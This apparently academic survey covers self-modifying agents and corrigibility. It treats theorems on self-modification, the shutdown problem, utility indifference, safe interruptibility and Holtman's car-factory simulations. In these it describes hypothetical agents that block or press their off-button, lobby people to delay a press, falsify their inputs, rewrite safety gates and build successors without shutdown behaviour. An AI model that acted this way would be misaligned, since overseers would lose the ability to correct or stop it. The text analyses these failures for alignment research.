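By Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the self-modification they make after one particular history. This is because the agent expects its present policy to choose all later actions, and neither its predictions nor its scores depend on the modification. It therefore has no motive to install "always 1" or to avoid it.

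Theorem 16 covers the realistic agent. If its initial policy π₁ is optimal, then every policy πₜ that it later adopts chooses actions that are just as good by the original function:

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)),

where h is the history so far and Q₁ is the realistic value of an action according to u₁. Everitt and colleagues state the theorem for agents that change their policy. It also covers agents that change their utility function, because a new function matters to a realistic agent only through the behaviour it produces.

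The proof is by induction on time steps. Suppose the policy in use at step t is optimal by u₁, and it could select a successor that would make a worse move after some percept. This successor never does better than π₁, and it does strictly worse after that percept. Since the model gives every percept a positive probability, the successor's expected value is strictly lower than that of π₁. An optimal policy won't select it, so the policy at step t + 1 is also optimal. The agent may still modify itself, for instance by installing a faster program that makes equally good moves.

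### The two conditions on the proof

The theorem requires the agent's belief (its world model) and its utility function to be modification-independent, meaning that each gives the same output for any two histories that differ only in how the agent has modified itself. The proof uses this to show that the best value still available depends only on past moves and percepts, not on which program made the moves.

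Because the utility function meets this condition, designers don't have to add a penalty for self-modification, which would also discourage harmless changes such as speeding up the code. But the condition is a real restriction on the belief, because it means that the world responds only to the agent's actions, not to its code. The Simpleton Gambit, which rewards an agent for becoming a particular program, breaks this condition.

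An agent can also have a reason to change its utility function when other people can see its goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe an AI system that promises to reward a person called Alice if she is nice to it. Suppose her niceness would raise the system's utility by 10 and giving the reward would lower it by 3. Once Alice has been nice, the system does better by withholding the reward. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the system gets 0. If it could visibly rewrite its utility function so that breaking a promise lowered its utility by more than 3, Alice would be nice, the system would reward her, and it would end up with 7 by its old function.

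The change serves the old function, as in Omohundro's revenge and bargaining cases, so a realistic agent would make it. Miller and colleagues expect such changes mainly when others can at least partly observe the agent's utility function and the agent cares how they treat it. A system far more powerful than everyone around it would have little reason to make them.

Theorem 16 is also limited to "on-policy" behavior, meaning the actions the agent actually takes. Suppose the chess agent always opens with its king's pawn. It could replace itself with a program that plays just as well after that opening but resigns in every game that begins with the queen's pawn. The agent would calculate no loss of utility, because those games never happen. If an engineer later started the program from a saved queen's pawn game, it would resign, and the theorem does not rule this out.

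### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard's earlier proof of non-modification, in *Model-based Utility Functions*, also concerns an agent that chooses an action and a next policy together and values them realistically. If switching to another policy brought a strict gain, that policy would have to do strictly better than the original after some observation. But the original policy already picks the best available pair of action and next policy after every history, and the available pairs include any that the new policy would pick. Switching therefore cannot bring a strict gain.

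Hibbard's agent keeps its present policy in a tie, so the proof shows only that some optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. An optimal policy that breaks ties differently might modify itself. Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement is true even of ignorant agents, which are indifferent between modifying themselves and not, and so stay as they are when ties go to the present policy.

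Neither result prevents the agent from improving its world model. An agent can't use its present model to foresee that a different one will predict better. As Hibbard explains, it has to compare models against its past observations, and this learning is part of the agent's definition rather than an action it chooses.

### How far the "if and only if" holds

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless "if and only if" the agent values its actions realistically. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI systems, interprets this as three findings: the realistic agent is proved safe, the hedonistic agent is shown to be dangerous, and the ignorant agent is risky because it is indifferent.

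This reading is more accurate than "only if", because Everitt and colleagues show that the other two kinds of agent have optimal policies that perform arbitrarily badly, but not that these agents must do harm. A hedonistic agent that has installed "always 1" might happen to keep playing good chess, and an ignorant agent might follow Hibbard's rule for ties.

Hibbard's rule would also be little help to an ignorant agent outside the model. In the model, an agent can always make the same chess move without the modification. But a cleaning robot might have to choose between a long corridor and a short cut over a kerb that could shake its memory chip loose. The ignorant robot doesn't count the damage, so it rates the short cut strictly better, and Hibbard's rule only breaks ties.

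The "if" half depends on what "harmless" means. Everitt and colleagues measure harm by u₁. A realistic agent is defined as one that maximises u₁ and correctly predicts its own future, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". The harder part of Theorem 16 is showing that its successors perform equally well. An agent that is harmless as measured by u₁ can still cause serious trouble for its designers.

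If u₁ is wrong, a realistic agent will resist correction as Soares and colleagues described. In the chess example, suppose an engineer's new function leads to play worth 0.1 per step by the old function. The change lowers the agent's total by the old function from 6 to 1.5, a loss of 4.5, so the agent would give up anything worth less than 4.5 to prevent it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of self-improving systems, lists as one requirement that authorised changes in human goals be distinguishable from unauthorised drift. A realistic agent judges both by u₁ and rejects either if it scores badly.

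The agent may also stop learning what people want. If designers plan to update u₁ as the agent learns more about their values, the agent has a reason to modify itself to prevent those updates. One way to avoid this is Daniel Dewey's proposal to weight a pool of candidate utility functions by their probability given the history. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, observes that the weighted sum is itself a single utility function that never changes. An agent with that function has no reason to stop learning, because learning is already part of its goal.

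Exploration is vulnerable for a similar reason. Designers often make agents try random actions so that they don't get stuck with a false picture of the world. If the chess agent counts what it might learn from these random moves and still expects 5.8 with them and 6 without them, it has a reason to remove them.

Finally, a realistic agent may falsify its inputs, as reward-seeking agents do with the delusion box. The chess agent's original utility function returns the latest reward, so it assigns a value of 10 to making the chess program report a reward of 1 at every step, and 6 to playing honestly.

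Philosophers also dispute whether rational agents have to be realistic. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so there is no later moment at which it fails to take the means to a goal it holds. The formal model rules this out by construction, because the agent chooses its next utility function while it still holds the current one, and uses the current one to rank the options. Theorem 16 describes agents built this way and doesn't settle whether rationality requires this design.

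### Agents that choose slightly worse than the best

Hibbard's 2014 restatement of the non-modification result added the assumption that the agent has enough computing power to carry out its calculations. No real agent could carry them out exactly in a complicated world. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether small imperfections cause only small losses.

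They kept the 2016 model, including unlimited self-modification, modification-independence, utilities between 0 and 1 per step, and an endless future with a constant discount factor. They also assumed that nobody can correct the agent. An ε-optimiser is an agent whose chosen action is worth at most ε less than the best one. Their Theorem 7 considers an agent that meets this standard at the first step. By step t, the actions of its later versions may be worth less than those its initial policy would have chosen, by an expected amount of up to

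min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)).

Because future losses are discounted, this limit grows exponentially until it reaches the most that any agent could lose. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the first step, so a disastrous loss far in the future can still fall within a small error allowance.

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agent may fall short of the maximum value of 10 by 1%. Tětek and colleagues construct a worst case in which each policy hands over to the next in a prearranged series. With these values, the agent could act perfectly for 44 steps and then never do anything useful again. Measured at step 45, the loss is the full 10, but discounted to the first step it is 0.9⁴⁴ × 10, or about 0.097, which is within the allowance of 0.1. Reducing ε a hundredfold, to 0.001, only delays the collapse to step 89.

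An agent that can't rewrite itself has to choose again at step 45, and it can't lose 10 then if its error is at most 0.1 at every step. The self-modifying agent can leave that step to a program with no such limit on its errors. The formula also averages over what the agent might observe. With the same numbers, a successor could be worthless from the second step onward if the first observation is one that had a 1% chance, because the expected loss is only 0.01 × 9 = 0.09.

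By contrast, Tětek and colleagues found that losses don't grow over time for a perfect optimiser with a slightly wrong utility function, belief or discount factor. Such an agent chooses its successors perfectly by its own standards, so they have the same error and no new ones.

| Imperfection | Most the agent can lose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions up to ε below the best | min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ)), growing with t | For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9: 0.1 at step 1, about 1 at step 23, 10 by step 45 |
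| Utility function wrong by up to ε per step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9: 0.2 out of 10 |
| Probabilities wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9: about 1.65 out of 10 |
| Plans with discount factor γ when the right one is a larger γ* | About (2γ*ᵏ − 1)/(1 − γ*), where γᵏ = ½ | For γ = 0.9 and γ* = 0.99: about 87 out of 100 |

A loss that doesn't grow can still be very large. The agent in the last row may give up all utility after about the seventh step to get the maximum before it.

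Setting ε to 0 recovers Theorem 16. Tětek and colleagues say that the theorem holds only "almost surely", meaning except in cases with probability zero, and that the original claim of certainty has easy counterexamples. The difference seems smaller than they suggest. Both papers assume finitely many percepts, each with positive probability, so no finite sequence of percepts has probability zero.

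These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that a typical agent would deteriorate this way. Someone who cares only about discounted utility has no reason to worry, since by that measure the total loss is never more than ε. The result matters if designers care about the distant future and use discounting only to make planning manageable. It is also unclear whether an agent that knew it was imperfect would be more reluctant to modify itself. Tětek and colleagues note that in their model the agent's reasoning about this would be subject to the same error.

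### The utility-learning tension

A self-modifying agent can keep its utility function and still damage its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses the term "utility-learning tension" for a mismatch between the standard an agent uses to approve changes to itself and the conditions it needs for reliable learning. The paper's agent makes a change if and only if it can prove from its limited evidence that the change immediately increases its utility. Unlike a realistic agent, it doesn't consider where a series of such changes will lead.

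The agent's task is to predict labels from examples. Suppose it classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial, and may raise the polynomial's degree whenever this increases its utility. A polynomial of degree d can match any labelling of d + 1 points. A higher-degree polynomial can always fit the existing data at least as well, but once the agent can match any labels, a perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the next label correctly.

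The VC dimension of a class of predictors, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues call a class learnable if some method gets close to the best predictor in it with high probability, using a number of examples that doesn't depend on how the data are distributed. Their main theorem is that the set of all predictors an agent could reach by modifying itself is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

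Limiting each version of the agent separately isn't enough. A class with a single predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but an infinite series of such classes can together contain predictors for every labelling of any number of points.

The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that the loss from each error is between 0 and 1, and that the agent changes only one kind of component at a time, such as its architecture or its update rule. It covers the number of examples but not computing time. Its proof applies the classical theorem on VC dimension to the combined class, so only the choice of that class is new.

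Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can destroy its own ability to learn, but this result needs stronger assumptions. There must always be a further change that raises capacity without worsening the fit, and the agent's utility function must directly reward capacity. Such an agent will obviously keep adding capacity. The proof doesn't show that agents with ordinary utility functions would do the same, only that the approval rule wouldn't stop them if changes that add capacity kept passing.

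As a safeguard, Wang and colleagues propose a "Two-Gate" rule. Every new version must stay within a class of limited capacity, chosen in advance, and its error on separate validation data must be at least 2ε_V + τ lower than the old version's. Here ε_V is the most that a validation score is likely to be off, and τ is the smallest real improvement worth having. Because the old and new scores could each be wrong by ε_V, the margin guarantees, with high probability, that the true error falls by at least τ. If τ = 0.02, an agent with an error of 0.30, in a class whose best predictor has an error of 0.10, can then make at most ten changes.

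The guarantee fails if the agent can rewrite the gates. An agent that gains utility from a forbidden change has a reason to loosen the rule that forbids it, and a second rule protecting the first would need protection too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this regress but don't claim to solve it. They also accept that large neural networks often learn far better than worst-case theorems of this kind would predict.

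Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) apply the idea to human correction in a later position paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. They imagine a learner that responds to both task rewards and corrections from people. If corrections tend to lower its reward, it may edit its update rule to give them less and less weight. It would still look competent and might pass every test of its current behaviour, but people could no longer change it. They call this "structural incorrigibility" because the agent doesn't need any wish to resist.

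They propose this pressure as a hypothesis and illustrate it with a small synthetic study. The 2025 theorem supports it less than the shared vocabulary suggests, because the theorem identifies a danger in too much capacity, whereas many of the failures in the position paper involve too little capacity or an update rule that has stopped responding. For example, a learner that has cut its options down to a single predictor can't change its behavior in response to feedback. It still counts as perfectly learnable, with a VC dimension of 0, because it always finds the best predictor in its class.

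## A fixed utility function that reads a button

An agent that judges every change by its current utility function will resist a correction that scores badly. Soares and colleagues asked whether designers could avoid this by building the correction in advance into an external utility function that depends on whether a button has been pressed.

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and keep itself correctable when it changes its own code or builds other machines. They studied shutdown, a crude form of correction, because it is a small problem to formalize, not because they expected anyone to fit shutdown buttons to real machines.

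### The shutdown problem

The model has three steps. The agent takes a first action a₁, observes whether anyone has pressed the button (and perhaps other things), and takes a final action a₂. The programmers supply two utility functions. The normal function U_N is their first attempt to describe what they want, and it may be wrong. The shutdown function U_S rewards shutting down safely. The problem is to combine them into one function U that meets five desiderata:

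1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause a press in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues argue against one obvious approach, which is to use U_N alone and add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. They say an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would search for ways to influence them that the penalties don't cover. They think it is a mistake to build a machine that runs such a search, even if its designers expect the search to fail.

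They also doubt that making the agent uncertain about its utility function is enough. Suppose it has to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and its programmers plan to express dissatisfaction if it does something alarming. It might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist being switched off when the programmers want it to stop drugging people. Uncertainty is more useful in a later model, the off-switch game, which makes different assumptions.

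### Balancing the two functions

The simplest combination applies U_N if nobody has pressed the button and U_S if somebody has. Suppose an afternoon of normal operation is worth 10 to the cleaning robot, an afternoon switched off is worth 4, and there is a 50% chance of a press. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. Pushing a cupboard in front of the button lowers utility by 1 but guarantees normal operation, so it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, and the robot blocks the button.

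If shutdown were worth 15, leaving the button alone would be worth 12.5. Giving up 1 to guarantee a press would be worth 14, so the robot would do that. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm to make people press it.

With these numbers, the robot leaves the button alone only if shutdown is worth between 8 and 12. If interfering reduced the robot's utility by 0.1 instead of 1, the range would shrink to between 9.8 and 10.2. More capable agents will presumably find ways to interfere that reduce their utility less, so the two scores have to match more closely.

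Setting the shutdown score to 10 in advance would not work for long, because the score has to change with the agent's prospects. If the robot learned at noon that a new wing had opened and that normal operation was now worth 20, it would score leaving the button alone at 15 and blocking it at 19, so it would block the button.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010) had proposed a way to do this in *Utility indifference*. In the motivating example, a person with a detonator watches an AI system. If the system values being blown up as much as defecting successfully, it has no reason to seize the detonator before defecting. Designers can arrange this without understanding the system's utility function if they can add a term to it.

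For the cleaning robot, this indifference correction adds 10 − 4 = 6 after a press. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (4 + 6) = 10, compared with 9 for blocking it. If shutdown is worth 15 instead of 4, the correction is −5, and leaving the button alone is still worth 10.

In the three-step model, the correction is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁],

where E stands for an expected value. The first term compensates the agent for what it would have expected without a press, and the second cancels what it expects from shutting down. As a result, for each first action, the expected value of U given a press equals its expected value given no press. This equality holds when the agent chooses its first action, before it observes the button.

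The probability of a press then makes no difference to the agent's choice, so the agent has no incentive to change that probability. It still shuts down after a press, because f doesn't depend on the final action and so the best final action is the one that maximizes U_S.

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, extended the method to a change from any utility function u to another function v. When the signal to change arrives, the agent's utility becomes

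v − E(v | change) + E(u | no change) + constants from earlier changes.

"No change" refers to a very unlikely event in which a random process blocks the signal permanently. Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely to maximise u before the change and v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Unlike with U_S, the programmers don't have to choose v in advance, but they need a rule for updating the function.

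Armstrong objects to the seemingly simpler approach of making the agent believe that nobody will ever press the button, because that condition is hard to define and because giving false beliefs to a very capable system could have unpredictable effects. The forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* adds that such a system could work out that people had altered its beliefs, and might change them back because it would still prefer one outcome to the other.

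### Indifference methods for reward functions

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, collect several related techniques and illustrate them with a robot at a concert. At the door, the robot gives wristbands to guests who are old enough to drink. Later, at the bar, it earns 1 for serving a guest who has a wristband and loses 1 for serving a guest who doesn't. Half the guests are adults, and a guest's looks correctly indicate whether they are an adult two-thirds of the time. People check 1% of the robot's decisions at the door, and it loses 1 for each mistake they find. Giving wristbands only to guests who look like adults earns about 0.5 per guest, while giving them to everyone earns 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband in order to sell more drinks.

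To prevent this, Armstrong and O'Rourke give the robot a corrective reward once, as it moves from the door to the bar. This reward equals the most the robot could still expect under the old reward function, minus what it expects under the new one. This cancels the gain from extra wristbands, so the robot does its job properly at the door and then serves everyone who has a wristband.

Two of their other methods rely on "unriggable" events, whose probability the agent's policy can't affect. The reward function can depend on whether a guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID, rather than on whether the guest has one. Designers can also make the agent act as if an unriggable event were impossible, by giving it a constant reward whenever the event happens. Its choices then affect its reward only when the event doesn't happen. A button press is riggable if the robot can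 prevent it, but a random process that determines whether the signal gets through need not be.

The methods differ in what they equalise and when:

| Version | Quantities made equal | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong (2010) | Expected utility for each result of a random event, among worlds with the same history | Just before the event |
| Soares and colleagues | Expected utility given a press and given no press, for each first action | When the agent chooses its first action |
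| Armstrong (2015) | Expected total after the change, and expected total if a random process had blocked the signal | When the signal arrives |
| Armstrong and O'Rourke | New expected reward plus the correction, and the best expected reward under the old function | Just after a set time, given the history so far |

It also matters which expected utility the compensation matches. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version that compensates the agent with the utility it expects once it has reached the button. If the agent then expects 8 from carrying on, but 9 from a route that never passes the button, compensation of 8 gives it a reason to take the other route. The paper suggests matching what the agent would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is 9 here.

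### Successors that ignore the button

The correction compensates the agent for everything it loses after a press, including losses that the designers want it to avoid. Suppose the cleaning robot is building a second machine and can gain 0.5 utility by leaving out the part that obeys the button. Normal operation is then worth 10.5. The shutdown function might give −100 to an afternoon on which the second machine keeps running after a press. The correction would then be 10.5 + 100 = 110.5, so the total after a press would still be 10.5. The robot would get only 10 by including the part, so it leaves the part out.

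Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. They prove that the agent would not accept even the smallest loss in U_N to make the machinery stop when someone presses the button, however large the penalty in U_S for leaving this out. It would be just as unwilling to accept such a loss to preserve its own shutdown behaviour when rewriting its code.

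They trace the failure to a tension between two of the desiderata. Making successors obey the button usually means giving up some U_N, but an agent that behaves exactly like a maximiser of U_N until a press will not accept that loss. Designers also should not tell the agent to put preserving shutdown above everything else, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

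The two 2015 papers disagree about whether Armstrong's version has this problem. Soares and colleagues say in passing that it does not. Armstrong accepts that the agent might not preserve the machinery for updating its values and might create sub-agents without it, but thinks a small adjustment to the method may help. The theorem supports Armstrong's more cautious view, because the agent maximises only u before its values are updated, so it would take the saving of 0.5. Armstrong also notes that an indifferent agent may take its button apart if it needs the materials.

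The correction itself is equally unprotected. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an agent would expect neither to gain nor to lose by deleting its corrective reward. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full value of the new reward function, so that the agent would gain slightly by keeping the correction.

### Planning as if no press will come

Before it observes the button, the corrected agent chooses exactly as a maximiser of U_N would if it were certain that nobody would press the button. A cleaning robot with this correction that knows the office manager will switch it off at noon still spends the morning preparing for the afternoon. Holtman simulated a car factory in which an agent with a related correction stops making petrol cars after the button is pressed. In one run, the agent gave up a step of production to improve its petrol-car line just before the press, and never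 used the improvement.

Armstrong concedes that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value later for a tiny gain under its current utility function, and says that indifference requires this.

The version that Soares and colleagues study has a stranger flaw, because an unpressed button can carry information. Suppose U_N gives 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, the expected value of U_N is 5. If it instead builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value of U_N given no press is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin.

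The agent has no incentive to change the probability of a press alone, but it does have an incentive to change the circumstances in which a press happens. It might take wild gambles and arrange for a press whenever it loses. If it had no access to the button, it might commit itself to destructive behaviour after any disappointing result, so that people would shut it down. And if people tended to press the button after events with high U_N, the agent would have a reason to change that tendency. The correction therefore violates both the desideratum against causing a press and the one against preventing a press.

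Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this problem. Timing can also help, because Armstrong's 2010 version compares only worlds with the same history up to the random event. If the coin lands before that event, the compensation for a shutdown after tails is based on other tails worlds, which are worth 0. Building the arm is then worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching.

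### Other reasons to touch the button

Indifference cancels the value of a press but not the value of its side effects. If the cleaning robot could earn an extra 0.2 by removing a dusty panel that holds the button's wiring, it would remove the panel, because 10.2 is more than 10.

Holtman simulated this too, with an agent that could press or disable its button, where doing so also changed car production at that step. When production fell by 1%, the agent left the button alone. When production stayed the same, it was indifferent, and when production rose by 1%, it either pressed the button or disabled it. Holtman recommends designs in which interference takes a lot of resources. For example, the agent could use its normal function only while it received signed permission messages from a remote centre. People would "press the button" by stopping the messages, and the agent would have to steal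 or crack a secret key to fake them.

### The verdict and the replies

Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals met all five desiderata and that the problem was "wide-open". They thought that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S would work, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

Even a perfect combination would need a good shutdown function, which is hard to write. If an agent is putting up a building when someone presses the button, stopping every crane at once could endanger people nearby. Taking down what it has built could require parts of the agent to stay active for days.

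Holtman blames part of the 2015 failure on using an external utility function and offers a recursive correction for a stored one. Holtman adds a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain the sensors and actuators it will need to shut down successfully.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) defends the kind of agent that Soares and colleagues warned about, which places a high value on being shut down. If it can reach its off-button, it will press it. If it finds a way to escape human control, it will shut itself down instead of harming people, and its designers will learn that it has become dangerously capable. The paper argues that the risk of such an agent manipulating people into shutting it down is not so serious. But this reply is most convincing when the agent can reach the button. Designers who want useful work from it would presumably have to keep the button out of reach, which would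 give it a reason to get people to press it.

### Correcting what the agent learns

The agents so far in this section plan with a model of the world that already includes the button. An agent that learns by trial and error may learn to avoid interruptions simply because they reduce its rewards. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong change how such an agent learns without changing its reward function. They assume the reward function is correct, whereas Soares and colleagues assume U_N may be wrong.

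Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour, not as an event in its environment. At step t, if there is a request to interrupt, the agent follows a separate interruption policy with probability θₜ. Otherwise, it follows its own policy. A policy is safely interruptible if θₜ can rise towards 1 while the agent still learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. This must hold for any interruption policy and any rule for when to interrupt.

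Whether this works depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both store an estimate Q(s, a) of the value of taking action a in state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, they move the estimate towards different targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) for any next action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the next action a′ actually taken

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. If an interruption forces a bad next action, Sarsa, unlike Q-learning, includes that action in its value estimate. In their counterexample, an agent can stay in a state where nobody interrupts it and get a reward of 0.9 per step, or move to a state that gives 1 per step but where an interruption forces it to leave with a reward of 0. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, staying is worth 1.8, and moving would be worth 2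 without interruptions. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75 even without further interruptions, so the Sarsa agent learns to stay. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

These results require a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, and bounded rewards. The learning rates must shrink, but not too fast. The agent must also try every action in every state infinitely often despite the interruptions, so θₜ cannot equal 1 from the start. One schedule that works is θₜ = 1 − c/log t, with c between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a request to interrupt would still fail about 7% of the time at the millionth step. A smaller c makes failures rarer but reduces exploration.

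Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that no computer could run. The agent learns to act well in every deterministic environment that a program could generate, even when it is interrupted often. Its shortfall from the best uninterrupted behaviour approaches zero only on average over time. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

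Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that safe interruptibility requires a set of states that excludes the agent and the shutdown signals, so it is a poor model of a robot that knows where its stop button is and how the button works. The definition also gives the agent no reason to maintain the interruption mechanism, because the target is the behaviour that would be best if there were no further interruptions.

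Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether all learning algorithms can be made safely interruptible, including those that search directly for a good policy without estimating the value of each action. They also say scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution. If people switch a robot off at 2 a.m. every day, they want it to finish or secure its work beforehand. It won't do so if it acts as though the interruption will never come.

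## A reward function stored in the world state

The agents Soares and colleagues studied had external utility functions, so nothing in the model could damage the part that gave them a reason to shut down. Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) put the agent's reward function in the world state, where accidents, other people or the agent itself can change it. The goal was a correction that makes the agent indifferent to a button press but still gives it a reason to protect the part of its function that responds to the button.

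### Two agents and two value equations

Holtman writes a world state as rx, where r is the stored reward function and x is everything else, including the people, the button and the agent's sensors and motors. The next state is sy, where s is the reward function stored at that point and y is everything else. The probability that action a leads from rx to sy is p(rx, a, sy). An action can include commands to machines that the agent has not built yet, so the model also covers new equipment and subagents.

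For comparison, Holtman first defines an agent with an external reward function R. Its world state is just x, and the value of a state is

V(x) = max over a of Σ p(x, a, y) × [R(x, y) + γV(y)],

where the sum runs over every possible next state y. The same R appears at every step, whatever happens in the world, so guarding it could never raise V.

The agent with a stored function reads r from the state and takes the action a with the highest

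Σ p(rx, a, sy) × [r(rx, sy) + γV(r, sy)].

The value function V now has two inputs, a function c that does the scoring and a state:

V(c, rx) = Σ p(rx, π(rx), sy) × [c(rx, sy) + γV(c, sy)].

Here π(rx) is the action that an agent storing r would take. The scoring function c stays fixed as the one the agent held when it began the calculation. The stored function can change from r to s, and the predicted behaviour changes with it. The second equation has no "max" because the present agent cannot choose actions for a successor that has a different function. This agent is realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense, but other processes in its world can also change its function.

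### The car factory

Holtman tested the design on a simulated agent that runs a car factory for 25 steps with a discount factor of 0.9. People prefer petrol cars at first, but later decide against them and press a button to say so. A petrol car is worth 2 before the press and −2 afterwards, while an electric car is always worth 1. In each step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, do nothing, or build nine petrol cars and use its remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without lobbying, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent's lobbying power is the number of steps by which one lobbying action moves the press.

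The simulated agent has a perfect model of this world and always finds the best plan.

| Lobbying power | Without a correction | With Holtman's correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lobbies once, in step 6, and gets an extra step of petrol production | Builds petrol cars until the press after step 6, then electric cars |
| 0.5 | Lobbies from the first step and delays the press | The same |
| 2 | Lobbies every other step from step 6, and nobody ever presses the button | The same |
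| 5 | Lobbies every fifth step from step 6, and nobody ever presses the button | The same |

Without the correction, even weak lobbying benefits the agent. By lobbying in step 6, the agent gives up one petrol car, worth 2. In return, it earns 20 instead of 10 in step 7, a gain of 9 after discounting.

Designers could balance the rewards by hand, as with the cleaning robot's shutdown score, and make an electric car worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbies for an earlier one. If people chose the number only when they pressed the button, the agent could lobby them about that choice.

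### The recursive correction

Let R_N be the normal reward function and R_S the one that applies after the press. The stored function R uses R_N until the press and R_S afterwards. In the first step after the press, it also adds a correction:

f(x) = V(R_N, R_N x) − V(R_S, R_S x).

The first term is the value under R_N of a future in which the agent stores only R_N. That agent has no rule about the button and keeps making petrol cars. The second term is the value under R_S of a future in which the agent stores only R_S. Both futures start when the button is pressed.

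Suppose the factory runs forever. Petrol production earns 20 per step under R_N, which is worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200. Electric production earns 10 per step under R_S, which is worth 100. The correction is 200 − 100 = 100. After the press, the agent expects 100 from electric cars plus the correction of 100, the same total of 200 it would have expected from petrol cars without the press.

The timing of the press therefore doesn't affect the agent's total. Lobbying would still mean one fewer petrol car, so the agent doesn't lobby.

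Soares and colleagues' correction instead starts from the action before the press, and compares the value the agent expects given a press with the value it expects given no press. In the factory, the agent can often predict a press with certainty. The expected value given no press is then undefined, because calculating it means dividing by the probability of no press, which is zero. When Holtman set such values to zero, the agent lobbied for a later press.

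Leaving out the two conditions meant the values were defined, but an agent with a lobbying power of 1 or more then lobbied for an earlier press. This version of the correction counts the last action before the press a second time. If the agent built nine petrol cars while lobbying, the cars score 18 under R_N and −18 under R_S, and the difference adds a bonus of 36. Discounting makes the bonus worth more the sooner it comes. Holtman's correction avoids this by counting only from the press onward.

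Holtman also simulated a version of the coin gamble in which the agent builds an arm that will press the button if it loses. Winning produces 20 cars and losing produces none. An agent with the 2015 correction gambled even when its chance of winning was 30%. With the recursive correction, the agent refused at 40%, was indifferent at 50% and accepted at 60%, so the arm did not distort its view of the odds. But the agent lost no utility by building the arm, and when it gambled and lost, the arm pressed the button. Holtman's remedy is again to make interference reduce the agent's utility.

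### What the agent will pay to protect

The recursive correction treats damage to the stored function differently from damage to the rest of the world. Its second term always describes an agent with an intact R_S, even if the real agent's copy is damaged. But it starts from the real state of the factory, including any broken machines. In the endless example, the agent's total at the press would be:

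| Condition at the press | Value of the real future by R_S | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything intact | 100 | 200 − 100 = 100 | 200 |
| Stored R_S damaged, so the agent makes half as many electric cars | 50 | 200 − 100 = 100 | 150 |
| Electric production line broken | 0 | 200 − 0 = 200 | 200 |

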